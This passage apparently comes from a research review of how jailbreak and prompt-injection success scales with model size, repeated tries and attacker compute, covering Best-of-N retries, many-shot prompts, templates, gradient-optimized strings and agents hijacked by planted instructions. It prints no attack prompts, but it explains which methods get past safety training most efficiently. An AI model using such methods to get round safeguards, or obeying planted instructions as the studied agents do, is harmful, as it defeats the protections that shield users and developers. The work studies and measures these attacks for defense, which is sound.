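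On the other three tests, which are jailbreaks, the more capable models were slightly less safe, but the evidence is weak. With 26 models, a correlation must reach roughly 39% in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the correlation for the rewriting attack does. The threshold should be even higher, because the sample includes eight sizes of a single model series, which aren't independent cases. The jailbreak prompts also came from an existing set prepared against other models, so the correlations only measure safety against transferred attacks. An attacker who adapts to each model might get different results.

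*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as finding that jailbreaks succeed less often against more capable models, but the table shows the reverse. The mistake is easy to make because most papers report attack success, and a negative correlation between capability and attack success would mean that more capable models are safer.

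Panfilov and colleagues' own experiments support the claim. Across 29 target models, attack success fell as the target's capability rose, once they excluded four early Llama models that were far more robust than their capability would predict. Ren and colleagues' sample includes all four, with middling capability scores. Two of Mistral's Mixtral models rank first and fourth in capability there, and Panfilov and colleagues describe the smaller one as having minimal safety training. Well-guarded models in the middle and a poorly guarded one near the top would both push the correlation in the direction that Ren and colleagues found. The sign of such a correlation therefore probably depends on which developers' models are in the sample.

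More recent correlations are also inconclusive. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. Attacks tended to succeed less often against larger models, but with only seven models this could easily be due to chance. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, twice the rate for a Llama model less than half its size. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents through text that the agents read. The correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science test was only −0.31, which could also be due to chance. Within Anthropic's Claude family, attack success rose as capability fell, from 0.5% for the most capable model to 1.3% for the least, but a model's family mattered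 more than its capability.

### Comparisons within a family

Comparing sizes within one family removes some of the differences between developers. Pal sent the same 400 harmful requests to twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. In both Qwen2.5 and Llama, the templates' success rate fell steeply as model size increased. As a harsh check on the judge, Pal also counted the template replies that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, assumed the judge had wrongly scored them all as successes, and subtracted them from the successes.

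| Model | Plain requests | With templates | Unclear replies | Templates minus unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

Pal concludes that size still has an effect after this check. The gap between the small models and the largest ones does persist, but the last column is almost flat from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Nearly all of the remaining fall comes between the small models and the 70-billion class, where the test conditions also changed. Pal ran the small models locally in a compressed 4-bit form and the large ones through hosted services, which may apply their own settings and filters. Pal didn't run any model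 both ways, which would have shown how much this matters.

Two other models in the study show that size and safety are only loosely related. The templates worked 25.4% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 41.0% of the time on Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion. Phi's rate was less than half that of the Llama model closest to it in size. Phi also ran locally in 4-bit form, so those conditions alone don't make a model easy to jailbreak.

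Other studies of model families find that attack success does not fall steadily with size. In *JailBound* (2026), success peaks at a middle size in three families: at 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Google's Gemma. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that a gradient-based attack worked better against larger DeepSeek models, with its success rate rising from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. The type of attack may explain some of the disagreement, since size may not affect fixed templates and optimized strings in the same way. With enough search, size may change only how much effort an attack takes. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports success against all 40 safety-trained models it tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, though larger ones tended to take more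 effort.

### When a weak model looks safe

Attack success could peak at medium model sizes because a very small model may be unable to produce the harmful answer or carry out the harmful action, so it scores as safe.

The problem is easiest to see with agents, which have to use tools correctly to do damage. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) tested Qwen3 models as agents on AgentDojo, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and succeeds if the agent carries them out. They also measured utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when not under attack, and how far the agent got through the sequence of tool calls the attack required.

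| Qwen3 agent | Utility | Attack success rate | Progress through the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 4B | 30.8% | 41.8% | 46.6% |
| 14B | 27.7% | 18.7% | 28.8% |

The smallest agent had by far the lowest attack success, but it also failed nine in ten ordinary tasks. Zhu and Yang warn against reading its low attack success as robustness. An agent with 8 billion parameters had the highest utility, at 32.1%, and attacks progressed furthest against it, at 51.1%.

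The 14-billion-parameter agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as the 4-billion-parameter one, yet attacks on it succeeded less than half as often, so incapacity can't explain the drop. The larger agent may be more robust. But Zhu and Yang apparently trained their attack on runs of the 4-billion-parameter agent and then changed only the target, so the attack may have suited that agent best. The task-completion figures are also rough, since the paper's defense experiments report a different figure, 54.0%, for the 4-billion-parameter agent.

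A quick check of ability can identify models that lack the basic skills a security test requires. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports a check in which four models each attempted ten trivial tasks that required a tool call. Three models completed all ten, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model completed none because it wrote ordinary text instead of calling the tool. The study classes that model's security as unmeasurable.

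Incapacity lowers the measured attack success rate of small models, so it can create or exaggerate a rise with size, or hide a fall. The falls that Pal found in Qwen2.5 and Llama are therefore unlikely to come from incapacity. Where the rate rises and then falls with size, the rise is much less trustworthy unless the study also shows that the small models could have done the harmful task. The filter that Howe and colleagues use solves this problem for classification, because an item counts only if the model first gets it right. On the refusal task, the filter shows only that the model refused at first, and that model might also have been unable to help.

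A successful jailbreak also does more harm on a more capable model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much performance Claude models lose when jailbroken, across 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. The smaller Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it reasoned at full length. Attack success rates count a muddled harmful answer the same as an expert one if the judge accepts both. A larger model could therefore be more dangerous to jailbreak even if attacks on it succeed less often.

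### What size can say about the two accounts

Pythia is the only family here whose models differ in almost nothing but size. Its mixed results are consistent with both accounts, since neither predicts that size alone makes a model robust, but the results are evidence against the simpler hope that it does.

Larger safety-trained models are usually harder to jailbreak, but this doesn't favor either account. If larger models learn more from each safety example, they might apply what they learn to a wider range of inputs, which would matter most under the distribution-shift account. They might equally have the capacity to learn the more complicated boundary that the worst-case account requires. Developers may also spend more on the safety of their largest models, in which case size itself wouldn't be the cause of their robustness.

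The peaks at middle sizes resemble the rise and fall that the distribution-shift account predicts for disguised requests. But if small models were simply unable to answer harmful requests, that would produce the same rise for any attack, disguised or not. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show that the small models could have answered the harmful request without the disguise.

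Pal's data allow a rough test of whether larger models are better at extending their refusals to disguised requests. If they are, templates should help an attacker less against large models than against small ones. Pal compared the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) with and without templates. Templates multiplied the odds by between 6 and 18 for each of the twelve models, and the average increase was only slightly larger for the small models. That difference almost disappears if the judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes. So the large models in this study refused more requests, both with and without templates, but templates weakened their refusals about as much as they weakened those of the small models.

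## How fast does success rise when an attacker simply tries again?

An attacker who gets a refusal can change the request a little and send it again. On most models researchers have tested, success keeps rising for thousands of tries, though more and more slowly.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent 159 harmful requests from HarmBench to chat models up to 10,000 times each, randomly changing the spelling, letter order and capitalization every time. Each try was independent of the earlier ones. A language model graded the answers, and people checked every answer it flagged. The models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the success rates are out of date. The shape of the curves relating success to number of tries still matters because most later work builds on it.

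Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. Retrying with random variations succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. The same attack reached 89% on GPT-4o and about 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant of the models. On GPT-4o, a run of up to 100 tries per request cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted most of these curves well:

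−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

A line through the two Claude figures gives a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many tries cuts the negative logarithm of the success rate roughly in half. On that line, success rises from 41% at 100 tries to 62% at 1,000, 78% at 10,000 and 88% at 100,000, though nobody tested 100,000 tries. Many of the models had a similar slope b and differed mainly in a, which sets the height of the line.

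If the power law holds, researchers can use a short test to forecast the success rate of a long attack. Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. Similar forecasts for 7,200 tries were off by 6.3 points for requests written in images and 2.5 points for spoken requests. The forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates but consistently too low for models with high ones.

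Randomly changing the prompt on each try made the attack much more successful. On three models, 500 varied tries succeeded on at least 3.5 times as many requests as repeating the unaltered request 500 times, and on one of them 22 times as many. Success also rose much more steeply with additional tries when the prompts were varied. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can get different answers. When the researchers minimized that randomness, the varied attack still worked, though its success rate on text fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points.

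### Why averaging produces a power law

A power law is surprising because no single request should follow one. If each try on a request succeeds with probability p, the request survives N independent tries with probability (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in the Best-of-N data that every request did follow its own exponential, and that the power law appeared only in the average over requests.

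The average success rate behaves differently because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average on the first try is 5.05%, the same as if every request had a 5.05% chance.

| Tries | Half at 10%, half at 0.1% | All at 5.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 55% | 99% |
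| 1,000 | 82% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

After 100 tries, the attacker has broken nearly all of the easy half of the requests and about a tenth of the hard half. Almost all further gains must come from the hard requests, so the success rate starts rising more slowly long before it reaches 100%.

Two groups of requests produce a curve with one slow stretch, whereas a power law requires requests at every level of difficulty, with fewer at each harder level. Suppose the number of requests with a success rate below 0.1% is half the number below 1%, the number below 0.01% is half of that, and so on. An attacker with N tries succeeds on most requests whose rate is well above 1/N and on few of those well below it. Making ten times as many tries lowers that threshold tenfold and halves the number of requests on which the attacker still fails. Since 10^(−0.3) is about one half, b is about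 0.3.

The general case takes one integral. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across requests. The average share of requests that survive N tries is

S(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

When N is large, only requests with small p survive, and for them (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN). If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) near zero, substituting u = pN gives

S(N) ≈ C × N^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b).

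Γ(b) is the value of the last integral, which doesn't depend on N. When success is close to 100%, −log(success rate) is nearly equal to S(N), so this is the power law in Best-of-N. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N, the density of success rates near zero must scale as p^(b−1).

The exponent b therefore measures how many requests are very hard. At b = 1, the density is flat near zero. When b is below 1, requests are concentrated near zero and success rises slowly as the attacker retries.

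The derivation also explains an exception. Success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the attack had broken every request within the budget, leaving no tail of very hard ones. But Hughes and colleagues report a 94% success rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after human checks, so the judge may have wrongly counted a few of those requests as broken.

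### Forecasts from a hundred tries

If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, it makes sense to estimate that spread directly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on simulated data with a known exponent. When they fitted the distribution of success rates, the error in their estimate of the exponent was roughly a tenth of what they got by fitting a line to the averages.

Feng and colleagues build a forecasting method on the same idea. They assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density near zero goes as p^(α−1), so α plays the role of b. If an attacker has already made n tries, the forecast for a larger number N is

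failures at N ≈ failures at n × (n/N)^α.

To test this, they ran three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini and scored each with two judges, giving 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They collected 10,000 outcomes per request to establish the true success rate at 1,000 tries, then tried to predict that rate from 100 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points.

The usual method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed, but a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a less than 1% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

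The fitted values also explain why random spelling changes overtake the trained string-writing model on GPT-4.1-mini. In the fits to the HarmBench judge's verdicts, the trained model succeeds about 27% of the time on the first try, against 15% for the spelling attack. But its exponent α is only 0.16, and a small α means slow growth, although one passage in the paper has this backwards. Ten times as many tries leaves 69% of the trained model's failures, compared with 43% for the spelling attack, which has an α of 0.37. A third attack, which rewrites the request, had an α of 0.99 on the same model with the same judge. The exponent therefore depends on the combination of model, attack, request set and judge, not on the model alone.

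The method can also predict how many tries are needed to reach a target success rate. Using data from 200 tries of the spelling attack on the Llama model, it predicted that 95% success would take 466 tries, and the true number was 484.

The Beta distribution is an assumption that passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three tended to have too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%. With only 159 requests, the check can also miss moderate departures from the assumed shape. The main forecasts cover a tenfold increase in tries, and when they are wrong, they are more often too low than too high. The line fits in Best-of-N were also too low on the most vulnerable models, so success may rise slightly faster than a power law predicts as the number of tries grows.

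### Does the power law hold at larger budgets?

Three papers from 2026 give different answers to this, and the disagreement is about the hardest requests.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, prove a formula that covers two cases. In the first, some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, and failures fall as a power law. In the second, even the safest request keeps some minimum risk m on each try. Failures after N tries are then approximately

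C × N^(−ν) × (1 − m)^N,

where C and ν describe how the rates are spread near the safest end. The last factor is exponential and eventually dominates. With a minimum risk of 1%, it is 0.37 after 100 tries and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* sampled many answers from Llama and OLMo models to harmful requests, with and without a string added by an optimized attack. Without the strings, the attacker's failure rate fell slowly as attempts increased, following a power law. With them, it fell much faster on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but stayed close to a power law on a stronger model, which the paper lists as GPT-Turbo-4.5. The abstract reports similar overall trends in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

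The proposed explanation is that a strong enough string raises the risk on every request, including the safest. Halder and colleagues support it with a simplified model of language borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. In it, possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the added string acts like a magnetic field that pulls the language model toward the unsafe ones. The power law survives a weak pull because some requests remain almost perfectly safe, but a strong pull leaves no requests that safe.

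A better prompt doesn't necessarily have this effect. Hughes and colleagues put many examples of bad behavior before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On their own, these examples succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Combined with random variation, they reached 74% after 274 tries, compared with about 6,000 for random variation alone. If such an addition multiplies every request's success rate by the same factor, the curve shifts left but keeps its exponent. The curve becomes exponential only if the addition also raises the lowest rates away from zero.

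Judge errors could produce the same pattern, because a judge that wrongly flags a fixed share of refusals makes every request appear to have at least some minimum risk. This would explain Halder and colleagues' results only if the judge made more errors on answers to the attacked requests than on ordinary refusals. That is possible, since refusals are usually the easiest answers to judge.

#### A drifting exponent

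*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and the usual reading of the exponential. The experiments used up to 400 requests and five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, and character changes served as a check.

In Biroli's theory, a request's success rate depends on the height of a barrier between safe and unsafe answers. Barrier heights follow a bell curve across requests, and the success rate falls exponentially with height, so the logarithm of the success rate also follows a bell curve. This makes very hard requests rarer than they would be under a power law. With the values fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, half of all requests have a success rate below about 1.2%, one in ten below 0.12%, and only one in 225 below 0.012%. The first tenfold drop in rate reduces the share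 of requests about fivefold and the second more than twentyfold, whereas a power law would reduce it by the same factor each time. The exponent therefore grows as the attacker uses more tries.

The measured exponent did grow, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of leveling off. The early rise doesn't distinguish between these laws. The failure curve starts out nearly flat under all of them, including the Beta distribution, because almost every request is unbroken at first. The evidence against a fixed exponent is the continued rise after that.

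Biroli also compared forecasts by fitting the bell curve and the Beta distribution to 100 noisy versions of each request and testing them on up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the bell curve's forecast of the share of surviving requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. The bell curve was also more accurate with stricter judges and on requests left out of the fit.

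This is good evidence about the shape of the curve on small models, but its practical value is less clear. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts diverge only when fewer than one request in 1,000 survives, and the test set had 400 requests. The fit also used 300 answers to each of the 100 noisy versions, or 30,000 answers per request, which is three times as many as the forecasted attack used.

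#### The hardest request on the list

Biroli's data did show an exponential curve at large budgets, but Biroli attributes it to the finite length of the request list. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the average follows that request's exponential curve.

A test repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests. Larger subsets departed from the slower curve at larger budgets, as expected if the hardest request in each subset causes the departure.

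The number of tries at which the break occurred also depended on the judge. With a judge that flagged 4.4% of answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the break came at around 100 tries. With a stricter judge that flagged 0.3%, it came at an estimated 20,000, beyond the 10,000 tries in the experiment. In a human check, only 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second.

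The theorem of Halder and colleagues and the finite-list argument use the same arithmetic, because both have a lowest success rate above zero, but they differ on what adding requests would do. If an attack gives every possible request a minimum risk, the break will stay where it is, but if the minimum is just the success rate for the hardest request on the list, the break will move whenever a longer list contains a harder one, as it usually will. Biroli showed that the break moves for random noise. The theory excludes attacks that optimize a string step by step, so this result doesn't settle whether strong strings create a real minimum on weak models. Running the subset test with those strings would settle it.

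#### Requests that never fall

A given attack might also never succeed on some requests. Feng and colleagues extend their model to allow for this. If a share π of requests has a success rate of exactly zero, the curve levels off at 1 − π.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on three open models protected by a defense that tells the model to check each request before answering. Depending on the model, the attack failed on all 100 tries for between 33 and 85 of the 100 requests. These results seemed to call for a Beta distribution with an extra group of requests whose chance of success is zero, but the fit failed. For the most vulnerable model, the fitted distribution gave 55.3% success at 100 tries, while the measured rate was 67.0%. Its forecast for 1,000 tries, 64.5%, was also below that measured rate.

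Zhang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about larger budgets. They explain that one Beta curve can't represent both the requests that broke on nearly every try and the long tail that rarely broke. A hundred failures in a row are also weak evidence that a request is unbreakable, because a request with a 3% success rate per try has about a 5% chance of producing them, and one with a 0.1% rate has about a 90% chance.

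#### How much the choice of law matters

These laws are hard to tell apart with the number of tries most studies can run. Suppose that 10% of requests survive 100 tries and that, at that point, this share is falling as N^(−0.3). All four assumptions about the hardest requests can match both figures. The table shows the share of requests that would survive longer attacks under each assumption.

| Assumption about the hardest requests | Proposed or used by | After 1,000 tries | After 10,000 tries |
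|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shrink by a constant factor (power law) | Hughes and colleagues; Feng and colleagues | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Logarithms of success rates follow a bell curve | Biroli | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Every request has at least a 0.1% risk per try | Halder and colleagues | 2.6% | Almost none |
| 5% of requests can never fall | Feng and colleagues, as an extension | 6.3% | 5.3% |

At 1,000 tries, the first two rows differ by 0.3 points, or about half a request out of 159. A developer who only wants a forecast for ten times the tested budget can probably use either. The minimum-risk and never-fall assumptions differ much more at 10,000 tries, where the first implies that almost every request falls and the second that one in 19 does not.

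These laws all describe repeated tries with an attack that doesn't change. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead compares several kinds of attack by how much compute the attacker uses. Its results follow a curve that rises quickly and then levels off.

### Uneven protection

A slow rise in success over repeated tries is good evidence that a model resists some requests much better than others. If each try had a 1% chance of success on every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack would have succeeded on 63% of requests after 100 tries and 99% after 460. It actually succeeded on 41% after 100 and 78% after 10,000. Some requests must have had per-try success rates well above 1%, and many others must have had rates far below it.

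Safety training may create some of this unevenness. Biroli fitted the same theory to Qwen2.5-7B before and after the training that turned it into a chat model. The typical success rate fell from roughly 50% to about 1%, but success fell far more for some requests than for others. Before the training, a fairly easy request (one standard deviation above average on the logarithmic scale) was about twice as likely to succeed on a given try as a fairly hard one (one standard deviation below). Afterwards, it was about 34 times as likely.

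That comparison has some weaknesses. Rates near 50% have little room to spread upward, which makes the untrained model look more even. These fits also used the lenient judge. And the pattern doesn't hold for every model. The same ratio was about 44 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 3 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 4 for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

Requests that take many tries on one model tend to take many on others. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of tries each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at between 0.6 and 0.8. Developers may all have trained most heavily on the same obvious dangers, which would fit the distribution-shift account. The exception was a Llama model trained with circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. Its ranking correlated with those of the other models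 at between 0.3 and 0.5, so the kind of defense seems to affect which requests are most likely to get through.

Some requests may be hard for reasons unrelated to safety. A request that calls for a long and specific answer gives the model more chances to fall short of what the judge requires, whatever its safety training covered. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same power law, with the same concentration of very low success rates, when small Pythia models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems, where there was no attacker and nothing to refuse. A power law therefore shows that requests vary in difficulty, but explaining why requires other evidence, such as whether the hard requests resemble the examples used in safety training.

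### Repeated tries and worst-case search

Both accounts predict that success rises with repeated tries, so a curve that climbs toward 100% doesn't by itself support the worst-case account. Success rises even when the attacker sends the same request every time and so isn't searching for a weak input.

Biroli calls Best-of-N "a worst-case attack" in the sense that, at any budget, the remaining failures come from the requests that are hardest for the attacker, so those requests determine how fast success rises with more attempts. In the worst-case account, the term refers instead to the inputs on which the model is weakest.

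Best-of-N with random variation works partly by finding versions of a request that the model is more likely to answer. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had worked once and resent each one 100 times. On average, the text prompts worked again about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If all variations of a request were equally good, fresh ones would work just as often, but for most requests to Claude, 100 fresh variations all failed.

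Best-of-N is a very inefficient way to look for a model's weak points because it doesn't use the model's replies to choose its next try. Hughes and colleagues also found no meaningful pattern in which changes worked. Like the attacker in the image example who draws noisy copies at random, a Best-of-N attacker needs a hundred times as many tries when a request's success rate falls a hundredfold. Whether a developer can count on that much protection depends on how much faster an attacker can find the weak points by using the model's replies.

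## How fast does success rise with compute spent on a better attack?

An attacker can spend compute improving a request rather than varying it at random. They can add examples, rewrite the request after each refusal or search for a string to append. *Scaling Trends* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Howe and colleagues, found that success rises smoothly with attack compute, whether or not the model has had adversarial training. How fast it rises depends heavily on the method, and it often rises slowest with the most technically elaborate search.

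### Adding more examples

The simplest way to strengthen a prompt is to lengthen it. Many-shot attacks do this by putting invented exchanges with a compliant assistant before the real request. They became practical during 2023, when developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. A typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of that year, and some held a million by early 2024.

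Anil, Durmus and colleagues found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that five invented exchanges had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers to requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Reading a prompt that long takes about as much compute as 140 plain attempts of 500 tokens each, plus the extra compute that very long texts need.

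The results follow a power law in the number of examples, n:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is an average over requests. P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, which researchers can measure even when the answer is too rare to appear in sampled replies. C sets the height of the curve (its intercept on logarithmic axes), and α sets how fast the model learns the bad behavior from the examples (the slope). If K is above zero, it limits how likely the harmful answer can become, however many examples are used.

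The number of examples an attacker needs depends heavily on whether safety training changes C or α. Suppose K is zero and the attacker wants −log P to fall to 1, which is a probability of 37%. This takes C^(1/α) examples, or 16 if C is 4 and α is 0.5. Doubling C raises the number to 64, while halving α raises it to 256. Training that changes only C multiplies the length of the attack by a fixed factor, and an attacker with a long enough context window can supply the extra examples.

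Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt had no examples but did not reduce the exponent. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that training the model specifically to refuse many-shot prompts also only delayed the jailbreak. Screening and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the success rate from 61% to 2%.

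Larger models were often easier to jailbreak this way. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples. Anil and colleagues think the attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, because performance on harmless tasks such as trivia questions follows the same kind of power law. Larger models tend to be better at in-context learning. Their greater vulnerability to this attack is a clear exception to the general tendency for larger safety-trained models to resist better. If the attack does use in-context learning, developers may be unable to slow the rise in success without damaging that useful ability.

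Later work suggests that fine-tuning can reduce how much an attacker gains from adding examples to a many-shot prompt. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reproduced the power law between the number of examples and the attack's effectiveness on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. The slope became flatter on all four test sets, and on three of them extra examples no longer helped the attacker. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, the original model gave an inappropriate reply at least 96% of the time and the fine-tuned one at most 3%. The fine-tuned model learned a harmless task from examples as well as the original did.

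Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs because their training attacks were more varied. Half of the attacks used made-up labels in place of the usual speaker markers. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. This fits the distribution-shift account well, since broader training changed the exponent, while narrower training had changed only the intercept.

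But their attacks were much shorter than the earlier ones. On the one test set where the slope still favored the attacker, they project that jailbreaks would start working again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because they give Llama 3.1's context window as 8,192 tokens, but the model accepts up to 128,000.

### Curves that level off

Other attacks improve the prompt in rounds. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four types on a single FLOPs axis: optimization of the prompt, self-refinement (in which a language model rewrites it), selection of the best of many samples, and genetic algorithms, which repeatedly mutate and recombine the most promising prompts. For each attack, it fits a saturating exponential to a success score. In its simplest form, this curve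 is

success = A × (1 − e^(−kF)),

where F is attack compute in FLOPs. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and k is the rate at which it gets there. The attack reaches half its ceiling after 0.69/k FLOPs, and every further 0.69/k halves the remaining distance. An attack can have a high ceiling and a low rate, in which case it looks poor in a short test and good in a long one.

Wang and colleagues found that attacks that work by prompting tended to use compute more efficiently than optimization-based ones. Their prompts were also stealthier.

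A fitted ceiling shows where a method stalls within the tested budget, so it can't be used to infer what share of requests is safe. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard requests, a saturating exponential fitted to the first 100 tries would put the ceiling only a little above 50%, even though success would eventually reach 100%.

### What a jailbreak costs

Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted attack success against cumulative compute for ten models from three families. They ran three attacks, each with ten tries per request, on 200 HarmBench requests. The first was a gradient-based search. The second was a rewriting attack, in which Qwen2.5-7B revised the request after each reply. The third was a template attack, which disguised the request with one of eight fixed templates, chosen at random on each try without using earlier replies.

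Each cell below gives the compute needed for 50% success, in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs), followed by the success rate after ten tries. The Tulu 3 rows show successive training stages of one open 8-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20; 99% | 16; 99% | 8; 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174; 81% | 34; 97% | 13; 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400; 73% | 39; 97% | 23; 94% |
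| Tulu 3, pretrained only | 59; 100% | 11; 100% | 9; 100% |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Not reached; 31% | Not reached; 42% | 52; 50% |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521; 52% | 80; 75% | 41; 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 504; 54% | 72; 79% | 26; 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached; 36% | 31; 98% | 21; 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189; 67% | 45; 75% | 25; 83% |

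The compute needed to reach 50% success rose twentyfold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest for the gradient-based attack, but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model against compute-intensive attacks but does little against low-compute ones.

The success rates support this, but the compute figures exaggerate it. A gradient step takes far more compute on a model with about 15 times as many parameters, so much of the twentyfold rise would have occurred even if the attack had needed no extra steps. Most of the template attack's compute goes to the judge, which is the same size for every target. Attackers who read the replies themselves don't need a judge, and each template try would then also take about 15 times as much compute on the larger model.

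The absolute compute figures also look too low. The paper's own formula gives about 32 TFLOPs for a single verdict from the judge, which is four times the total reported for jailbreaking the smallest model with templates.

Later training didn't always make a model more robust. Tulu 3 was hardest to jailbreak after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned from example conversations. It became easier to jailbreak after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the template attack's success rate was 90%, up from 50% after supervised fine-tuning. Developers normally release the final version, which in this case wasn't the most robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewards for correct answers made careful refusal a lower priority, but they didn't test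 either explanation.

The extra safety training on Qwen3-4B helped against rewriting, made little difference against templates, and nearly doubled the success of the gradient-based attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that this training used attacks in natural language, which optimized strings don't resemble. That difference could explain why the training didn't help against optimized strings, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to them.

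Protection also varied by subject. On the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, the compute that templates needed for 50% success varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with harassment near the top of the range and cybercrime near the bottom. On JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests, the range was about threefold. For cybercrime and illegal activities, attacks achieved more success per unit of compute on the safety-trained model than on the ordinary one. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the cause is uneven coverage in safety training data, where some categories have more than three times as many examples as others. If so, the distribution-shift account also explains differences within a single model.

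### Optimized strings against fluent prompts

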